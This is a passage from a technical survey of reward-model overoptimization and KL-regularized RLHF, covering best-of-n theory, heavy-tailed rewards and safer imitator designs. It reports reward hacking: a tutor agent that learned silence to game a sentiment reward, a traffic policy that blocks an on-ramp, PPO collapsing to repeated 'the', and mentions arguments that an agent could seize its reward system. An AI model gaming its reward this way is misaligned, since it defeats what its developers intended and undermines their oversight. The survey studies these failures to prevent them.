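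Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. The proxies became more robust from round to round, especially when the researchers trained them on all the comparisons collected so far. In most versions of the procedure, the gains tapered off after three rounds. Fresh data reduced overoptimization, but a small amount remained after the fourth round in every version.

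### Theories of best-of-n

Several papers have tried to explain the best-of-n curve mathematically. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call the point where it stops rising and starts to fall the hacking threshold, and they offer an algorithm for finding it.

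The theorem covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which seems too broad. Suppose a response at position u in the proxy's ranking has a true reward of u − u^10 + 5u^1000. Responses near the top are worse than those a little lower down, but the very highest are the best. The average of u^k for the best of n draws is n/(n + k), so the average true reward rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.36 at n = 30 and rises again to 0.54 at n = 100. Guaranteeing a single peak therefore requires a further condition on how the true reward varies with the proxy's score.

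*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the regret of best-of-n, where regret is the shortfall from the highest achievable true reward. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, but a second part, which depends on the proxy's largest error, remains however many responses the developer draws. This second part is larger when the reference rarely produces the responses that score highest under the proxy or the true reward. Two best-of-n policies with the same n and nearly the same KL can therefore have very different upper bounds on their regret.

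They also analyze the softer, partly random selection rule described earlier. With 1,000 responses, if the rule favors the highest possible score over the lowest by a factor of e², or about 7.4, its KL is at most 2 nats, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-n by the usual formula. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and another language model as judge, quality fell at large n when the proxy was weak, and softer selection reduced the fall.

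### How much KL the data can support

The OpenAI study left open how the right amount of KL depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad and colleagues studied this question with a similar setup and newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, enough for best-of-n to reach about 8 nats of KL.

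Their theory limits the gain in true reward to roughly √(2 · min(KL, ln M)) standard deviations, where M is the number of comparisons. They adjust M for how many of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL passes ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify at most about 2.3 more nats of KL.

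In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, and ln M explained 99.0%. A statistical test did not show which fit better. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better in the tests. The law fit less well when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

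Best-of-n and KL-regularized optimization gave nearly the same fits. But for KL-regularized optimization, Aouad's team reweighted the 8,192 responses using the formula for the ideal policy, π*, instead of training a policy. This ruled out changes that increase KL without increasing reward, which PPO may have made in the OpenAI study.

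## A tutor agent with a fixed KL budget: when the reference is only an imitation

Gao's team showed that a model's answers can get worse while its KL divergence from the reference is still moderate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and a careful imitator gives some probability to things people would never do, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. An optimizer can make those things common with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. When the researchers tested part of this idea, an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing.

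### A teacher rewarded for cheerful replies

The experiment used the base version of Mistral's language model Mixtral 8x7B to write the lines of a simulated student. The same model was the reference policy for the agent, which wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1, which was a small sentiment model's score of how positive the reply was. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. A cheerful student is plausibly a sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but nobody would want a teacher to maximize cheerfulness.

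The researchers first tried the usual penalty with a fixed coefficient. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. So they built a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode into the network. One output sets the share of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The others specify changes to Mixtral's next-token probabilities, and the system blends the changed and original probabilities in the proportion that gives the chosen divergence. It then subtracts the selected token's log-ratio from the budget.

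They used PPO to train three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the 10-nat agents earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. That is reasonable in a study of what well-optimized agents do, but with three agents left at each budget, we can learn little from the results about how often training ends this way.

### Paying once for silence

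An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply can earn nearly 1, but it takes up more of the 256 tokens. As a made-up example, ten exchanges of 25 tokens that score 0.9 each would earn 9 points, while thirty silent exchanges of 8 tokens would earn 15. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The agents also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more exchanges.

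The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few replies. Mixtral seldom starts a conversation with silence, but it tends to continue a pattern already in the text, as GPT-2 does with repeated phrases. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicts another one, so the agent can write it using almost none of the budget. The student's silence doesn't count because the budget covers only the teacher's tokens.

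A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to remove the blank lines or guarantee silence. They still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
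| Base model against 20-nat agents | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

The 95% margins range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, about what 300 independent comparisons per pairing would give, so they probably leave out any differences between training runs. The judge was a single language model, and its verdicts show which side of a pairing it preferred, but not how much worse the teaching was. The main finding doesn't depend on the judge, though, because the empty lines are visible in the published transcripts.

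### Why the total matters more than the average

Spread over 256 tokens, 10 nats averages 0.039 nats per token. This is less than half the divergence of Policy 1 in the earlier four-answer example, and that policy only gave the usual answer slightly more often. A developer who saw only the average might conclude that the agent had barely changed.

The researchers retrained the agents on longer episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget. The agents did not behave more normally, even though the budget had to cover more tokens. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Once an agent has used the part of its budget needed to enter the silent pattern, it can stay silent for the rest of the episode, however long that is.

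Suppose a reference model falls into some odd pattern once in 22,000 episodes and always continues it to the end. A policy that enters the pattern every time has a divergence of ln 22,000, or 10 nats, however long the episode is. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.001 nats per token, although the policy's behavior has changed completely. A developer who allows 0.039 nats per token over a 10,000-token episode allows 390 nats in total.

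Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence. A high total can come from many harmless changes, but a low total is more informative. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total for an episode is 0.02 nats, the probability of any kind of episode can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. A limit of 0.02 nats per token gives no useful assurance about a long episode.

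### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A developer who penalizes divergence from an imitator usually wants the new policy to stay close to the people it imitates. The two divergences are related by

KL(π‖person) = KL(π‖imitator) + average over π's outputs of ln( imitator(y) / person(y) )

The last term is the imitation error, and it is large when the new policy often does things that the imitator makes far more likely than the person does. Training an imitator on human data reduces KL(person‖imitator), but this does little to limit its errors on outputs the person never produces, and an optimizer may favor those outputs.

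Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to prove that the error can be unlimited. Suppose the person's coin never lands heads and the imitator's coin lands heads once in 200 flips. The divergence KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that uses the imitator's coin has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. A policy that lands heads every time is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator, which is within the tutor agent's smaller budget.

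It is reasonable for the imitator to give heads some probability after seeing only tails. After 198 tails in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard Bayesian estimate, gives heads a probability of 1 in 200. More data increases the KL divergence slowly, so even after a million tails, a policy that always chooses heads is only 13.8 nats from the imitator.

The researchers suspect that the tutor agent exploited an error of this kind. If a policy with a divergence of 10 nats does something in every episode, the reference must do it in at least one episode in e^10, or about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real transcripts would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who makes remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced Mixtral's training data. They acknowledge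 that this is a guess, and it depends heavily on how reliably the agent falls silent. If the agent did so in only half of its episodes, the reference would need to do so in only about one in 2 billion.

### Why more data doesn't close the gap

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person's actions.

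Take an event that has never happened but is easy to describe, such as a clock reaching a certain round number. For every program that fits the person's behavior so far, there is a longer one that does the same until the event and then switches to maximizing reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio. When the event arrives, programs that now predict reward maximization therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and for any sequence of actions

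imitator(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · maximizer(actions)

The reward-maximizing policy thus has a probability ratio of at most 2^Δ everywhere, so its KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or Δ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69Δ nats. The paper's theorem divides by log 2 where it should multiply. With natural logarithms, the printed limit is 1.44Δ nats, about twice what the proof supports. The printed limit still holds because it is larger than the proven one, but it makes the result look weaker than it is. With the correct conversion, a 20-nat budget leaves room for any such switch that takes up to 28.9 bits to describe, whereas the printed conversion would guarantee this only up to 13.9 bits.

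Replacing the KL budget with a quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio wouldn't remove the problem, because the proof bounds that ratio itself. If the reference is this imitator, a cap of 2^Δ or more still permits the reward-maximizing policy.

The agent can start in a familiar situation and copy the imitator, which uses none of its KL budget, until something simple and unprecedented happens. It can then spend the whole budget. More training data makes some simple events familiar, but the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so there is always an easily specified future time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

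Δ has four parts: the length of a description of the event, the length of the reward function's program, a small constant for the search procedure, and the length of a number that sets how much reward the search looks for. The researchers acknowledge that the last part is harder to interpret. That number has to be scaled by the probability of everything the agent has observed, which becomes tiny over a long history. If those observations have a total surprisal of about a million bits, giving the order of magnitude alone would usually take about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The researchers expect simple patterns in how predictable the history is to shorten this description. Without such patterns, the bound would grow slowly with experience, even if simple new events kept occurring.

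The theorem also does not show whether the reward-maximizing policy is harmful. To argue that it is, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the system that issues it and preventing people from interfering. Someone who rejects those arguments can accept the theorem and worry much less about it.

Readers raised another objection in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One argued that if an agent can predict from experience what will earn reward in a new situation, an imitator should also be able to predict normal behavior there. The reply was that reward carries over to new situations more easily than behavior does. A person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps the person would never take. The theorem doesn't depend on who is right,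 because the imitator may be nearly certain that the person would behave normally and an optimizer can still exploit the small remaining probability.

### What the tutor experiment leaves unconfirmed

The tutor agent redirected an imitator into a simple pattern with a small total KL divergence, as the proof describes. But the imitator, Mixtral, isn't a Solomonoff inductor, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The theorem also relies on reward-maximizing behavior being simple because a short program can find it by searching for what maximizes reward. The agent's silence is simple for an unrelated reason, and the researchers say they haven't verified this part of the argument. In the conference version, published under the same title, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

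The experiment doesn't separate the imitator's errors from ordinary pattern continuation either. A human teacher given a transcript with ten silent turns might well stay silent too. Measuring the imitation error directly would require data on how often people fall into such a pattern, but the researchers relied only on their own judgment.

One participant in the forum discussion compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to make large mistakes. They suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that both the tokens of a transcript and a high-level summary of it would have to look normal. A summary's divergence can't exceed that of the full transcript if both are measured against the same reference model, so this would help only if developers had a better model of normal summaries than of normal text.

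### The case against total variation

Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation distance would be a much worse measure to limit than KL divergence, even with a perfect copy of the person as the reference. It depends on how much probability moves but not on where it goes, so an agent gets the most reward by moving as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest expected reward. They prove that under such a limit, only these actions become more likely than they were under the reference.

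In the four-answer example, suppose the proxy reward is highest for D, which the reference never gives. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the policy answer D 10% of the time, but any finite KL budget rules D out.

This argument is strongest when the reference gives the bad action a probability of exactly zero, which Solomonoff imitators and language models hardly ever do. When the probability is tiny but positive, the comparison depends on the size of the limits. The earlier KL budget of 4.6 nats lets the probability of a one-in-a-million action rise to 38%, while a total variation limit of 0.1 caps it at about 10%. A total variation limit of 0.001 over an agent's whole lifetime would raise the probability of any disaster by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it would also leave the agent almost no room to improve on the reference.

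### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. Their replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

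Suppose two models are equally plausible.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the first model is right, the person never does C. The Bayesian average gives C a probability of 5%, which an optimizer could amplify, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero.

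As long as the true model of the person is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The imitation error in the earlier formula then can't be positive, so

KL(π‖person) ≤ KL(π‖pessimistic imitator)

A policy that stays within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. To keep the true model in the set, the imitator includes every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For 99% confidence and a starting weight of one in a billion, α would have to be below 10^(−11).

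A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, so it asks for help more often. The requests still become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models and needed about 487 answers from the agent over 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The example tested the imitator alone, without an optimizer that might exploit it.

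An optimizer held to a KL budget against the imitator must be free to decline to act, preferably by handing the decision to a person. If the imitator's probabilities for actions add up to 0.8 at every step, a policy that always acts diverges from it by at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per step. That policy would use up a 20-nat budget in about 90 steps.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a useful scale. The exact version has to track an enormous set of models, and there is no established way to approximate it with neural networks. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse the obvious substitute, which is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them assigns, where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee depends on the set including a correct model of the person, and networks trained on similar data could all share the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues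 also accept that a system held this close to human behavior would achieve less than a superhuman one could.

### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical algorithm that resembles the pessimistic imitator. The algorithm draws an output from the average of k models' distributions. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the mean of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it abstains. With two models, s = 1 and a single try, it reproduces the last row of the table above, except that it abstains where the imitator would ask for help. It needs only the probabilities that the k models give to each candidate. But a few models can't cover every plausible account of a person's behavior, so the algorithm lacks the imitator's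 guarantee of staying close to that person.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. They defend imitation without an optimizer, so their position is compatible with the tutor study, in which the trouble came from optimizing against the imitator.

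*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL constraint. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much more to lose than to gain from trying something new. If L is 1,000, a new plan with a reward of 1 but a one-in-a-thousand chance of −1,000 has an expected value of about zero, so the agent prefers to keep earning 0.8. When the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

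The design uses the difficulty behind the 2024 theorem as a safeguard. In an unprecedented situation, the idealized reasoner can't rule out simple possibilities, including, in this design, a terrible reward. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it, and that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, nearly all the time. Like the 2024 theorem, these results concern an idealized agent that no computer can run exactly. The agent's safety also depends on how its mentors behave, since it may repeat anything they have done.

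## Heavy-tailed rewards: very high reward at almost no KL divergence

The tutor agent needed a budget of 10 to 20 nats to change its behavior. With some reward functions, however, a policy can raise its average proxy reward enormously at almost no KL divergence, and its true quality need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, which means roughly that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than exponentially as the score rises. But most of the open reward models that researchers have measured look light-tailed on ordinary text.

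### Heavy and light tails

Let F(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. The reward has a heavy tail if, for every positive number a,

e^(a·t) · F(t) → ∞ as t → ∞

When a distribution has a heavy tail, F(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A light tail shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve. The normal distribution has a light tail, while power laws such as 1/t² have heavy ones. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution spanned a range of less than 10, while 10,000 draws from a power-law distribution included values around 400.

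### A higher average at almost no cost

Suppose F(t) = 1/t² for t of at least 1. The average reward under the reference is then 2. Responses that score above one million occur once in a trillion times, and their average score is two million. Now let a new policy produce them once in 100,000 times and keep everything else in its original proportions. The KL divergence is

0.00001 · ln( 0.00001 / 10^−12 ) = 0.000161

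0.99999 · ln( 0.99999 / (1 − 10^−12) ) = −0.000010

or about 0.00015 nats in total. The boosted responses add 0.00001 × 2,000,000, or 20 points, so the average reward rises from 2 to about 22.

A higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold | Reference probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 22 |
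| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 22 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00000022 | 22 |

(The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row, which is why the next section considers it as a remedy.)

The general proof takes the same steps. Choose a number c and a high threshold t, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

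(c/t) · ln( 1/F(t) )

If the tail is heavy, then for any positive a, ln(1/F(t)) is below a·t once t is large enough, and the divergence is then below a·c. So the divergence can be made arbitrarily small for any c, however large.

This doesn't work when the reward has a light tail. If F(t) = e^−t, then ln(1/F(t)) equals t, and a gain of c points requires a KL divergence of about c nats however high the threshold is. With a normal distribution, raising the threshold increases the divergence required for the same gain.

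To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The new distribution over responses determines the next-token probabilities, and the KL divergence for the whole response is the same small number. Increasing the KL penalty coefficient β does not help, because with a heavy-tailed reward the sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β, so no policy maximizes the penalized reward.

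### Why quality need not improve

Kwa's team write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the reward model's error. In the table's middle row, the new policy differs from the reference in about one response in 100,000. If V runs from 0 to 1, its average can rise by at most 0.00001, while the average proxy reward rises by 20. More generally, they prove that if V is light-tailed under the reference, V's average under the new policy approaches its average under the reference as the KL divergence approaches zero.

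They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. "Catastrophic" here means the optimization achieves nothing. The policy may be no more harmful than the reference, although low KL doesn't rule out harm, as the earlier lethal dose example showed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

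### When the error is light-tailed

The result is much better if V and X are both light-tailed and independent of each other. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/β), which splits into two factors:

exp( U/β ) = exp( V/β ) · exp( X/β )

If X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't favor good or bad responses, so the policy has the same average quality as one trained on V directly, although some of its divergence comes from favoring responses with high error X. For example, if V and X are both normal with a variance of 1, average quality rises by 1/β and the divergence is 1/β² nats. At β = 1, quality rises by 1 point with a divergence of 1 nat, and at β = 0.1 it rises by 10 points with a divergence of 100 nats. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if V has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises average quality without limit.

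This theorem is stated slightly too broadly, because its definition of a light tail includes exponential tails. If X has the tail e^−t and V is normal with a variance of 1, no best policy exists when β is 1 or less. For larger β, the best policy raises average quality by at most 1. The conclusion does hold when both tails shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

Kwa's team also studied a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only the responses with a proxy reward above some threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score is almost always due to a very large error. If the error's tail is thinner than exponential, average quality rises without limit.

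Best-of-n sampling on problems with a right answer depends on a similar comparison. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) points out that the method succeeds if the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. If about 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, the highest of their scores must exceed the highest of the other 800 or so, so the result depends on the upper tails of both groups.

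### Independence is doubtful

The light-tail guarantee (Theorem 4 in the paper) and the two threshold results (Theorems 5 and 6) assume that error and quality are independent, but the theorems about heavy tails and KL divergence (Theorems 1 to 3) don't. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that introduced the KL result, calls independence the weakest assumption of its authors' earlier work on thresholds.

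Gao's team saw gold reward fall under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on quality, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Selecting for high errors may also select for features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

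It isn't enough to assume only that the reward model is right on average at each level of quality. In the paper's counterexample, true quality V is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy scores a response exactly if V is above 1 or below −1, but adds normal noise with a variance of 4 if V is in between. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a response with V between −1 and 1 as from one with V above 6. The paper says that the average quality of the top scorers approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but the counterexample still works because average quality doesn't keep rising with the threshold.

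Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average quality of responses that score above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that quality varies more than the error, which makes this fraction positive, so quality keeps rising with the threshold. Without that assumption, quality can fall even when the tails are normal. For example, if the error has four times the variance of quality and a correlation of −0.75 with it, average quality falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold.

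They also construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst responses. As the threshold rises, average quality falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome. A participant in the forum discussion of Kwa's result went further and argued that without independence, one can predict effectively nothing.

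### Measuring the tails of reward models

Nobody can observe the error X directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy reward. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also used the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a tail shrinks. Starling's estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated at lower ones. A steady 0.20 would indicate a power law of about 1/t⁵, which is heavy-tailed.

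But random tokens are a poor reference for a chat model, so the team also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores for these were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. This test is more relevant, but 16,000 responses are too few to learn much about very rare ones. If one response in a million had an enormous score, the sample would have only a 1.6% chance of including one.

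To look further into the tail, they searched for high-scoring strings with a method that attackers use to break chat models' safeguards, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. As the first section explained, a policy that departs from Llama 2-chat only to write the best of these strings 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The string had a reward of 2.24, so the average reward rises by only

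0.01 · ( 2.2377 − (−0.3329) ) = 0.026

(The paper omits the minus sign on the base reward of −0.3329, and as printed, the gain would be only 0.019.) At β = 0.1, the penalty would be about 50 times the gain. A policy could use the same 13.35 nats to keep only the best one in about 630,000 ordinary responses, raising a normally distributed reward by about five standard deviations. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, so others may score much higher.

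Later measurements of ordinary responses found similar results. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores for common prompts with a Nemotron reward model, though some prompts had outliers at the low end. In *AdaBoN* (2025), one reward model's scores had their longer tail on the low side for most prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely fitted a normal curve. Aouad and colleagues plotted their gold model's scores for four prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and found that they need not be normal, although a tail can differ from a normal one and still be light.

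Two other papers report long or heavy reward tails, but their results are less worrying than they sound. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a long right tail in every reward model it tested, but it scored all possible one-token answers to a question, including those a chat model would almost never give. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports that reward tails range from light to heavy across 500 prompts. But its rewards have a maximum of 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa's sense. The paper uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to that maximum.

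These estimates are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa's team didn't fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check whether the fitted shape stays stable.

### Making the tail heavy on purpose

Because natural reward models looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues built heavy-tailed ones. In a simulation of best-of-n where error was independent of quality, quality rose steadily up to n = 65,536 when the error was normally distributed. With most of the heavy-tailed errors, quality rose at first, then began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, quality never rose significantly. Heavy-tailed error can therefore produce a rise and fall like the one Gao's team observed, even when error and quality are independent.

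They also trained Pythia 1B with PPO. The reward model's score stood in for true quality, and the proxy reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later, its responses were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion.

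In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a proxy's scores to a power of up to 10, keeping their signs. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 4 becomes 65,536, but the ranking of responses doesn't change. With these stretched scores and a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference.

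In their other experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a small model to find token strings that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. Under a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores eventually fell. This is evidence that optimization can lead a policy to extreme scores that ordinary sampling misses. It doesn't show that the reward was heavy-tailed under the original model, as Kwa's theorem requires.

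### Whether training would find such a policy

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies with low KL exist, but training may not find them. They think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which might allow quality to rise too. In the worked example, the policy in the middle row depends on responses that the reference produces once in a trillion samples. If a training run sampled a million responses from the reference, the chance of getting even one of these would be about one in a million. The reward in the "the" experiment was easier to exploit because each extra use of the word raised it, so the model could increase its reward in small steps.

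They think the danger is greater if developers hold KL to a fixed limit or target. Suppose a policy can adjust how often it exploits the reward model, how extreme those exploits are, and how good its other responses are. Once the exploits supply nearly all the proxy reward, making the other responses somewhat worse loses little reward and lets the policy use more of its allowed KL divergence on more extreme exploits. They expect the quality of the other responses to end up near the reference's level, though their argument is informal.

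If the reward has an upper limit, a policy can't get arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL divergence. Technically, every reward model that scores texts of limited length has a highest possible score, but that score may still be large enough for the effect to matter in practice. Developers can also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would have prevented the runaway reward in the PPO experiment.

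Whether rewards are heavy-tailed probably depends on the task, and published measurements for agent tasks seem to be lacking. A coding agent that earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing has a bounded reward, which cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa's team give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profit, which could be heavy-tailed because financial returns are known to be. Clipping that reward would remove the agent's incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

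## Traffic, insulin and chatbots: chi-squared divergence and the distribution of states

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can gain 20 points with almost no KL divergence, but in the earlier example its chi-squared divergence stayed at about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing chi-squared divergence instead of KL. They also propose comparing how often two policies reach each situation, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose there. In their insulin and pandemic simulators, the second change made the larger difference.

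### Proxies that track the goal under ordinary behavior

One test simulates cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp, with the AI controlling some of them. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. When people drive, the two rewards are correlated. But a policy trained only on average speed stops a car on the on-ramp and leaves it there. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while the cars stuck behind the stopped one never arrive.

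To describe where a policy spends its time, Laidlaw's team use its occupancy measure:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps have 63% of the weight. J(π, R) is the average reward R of policy π over this distribution.

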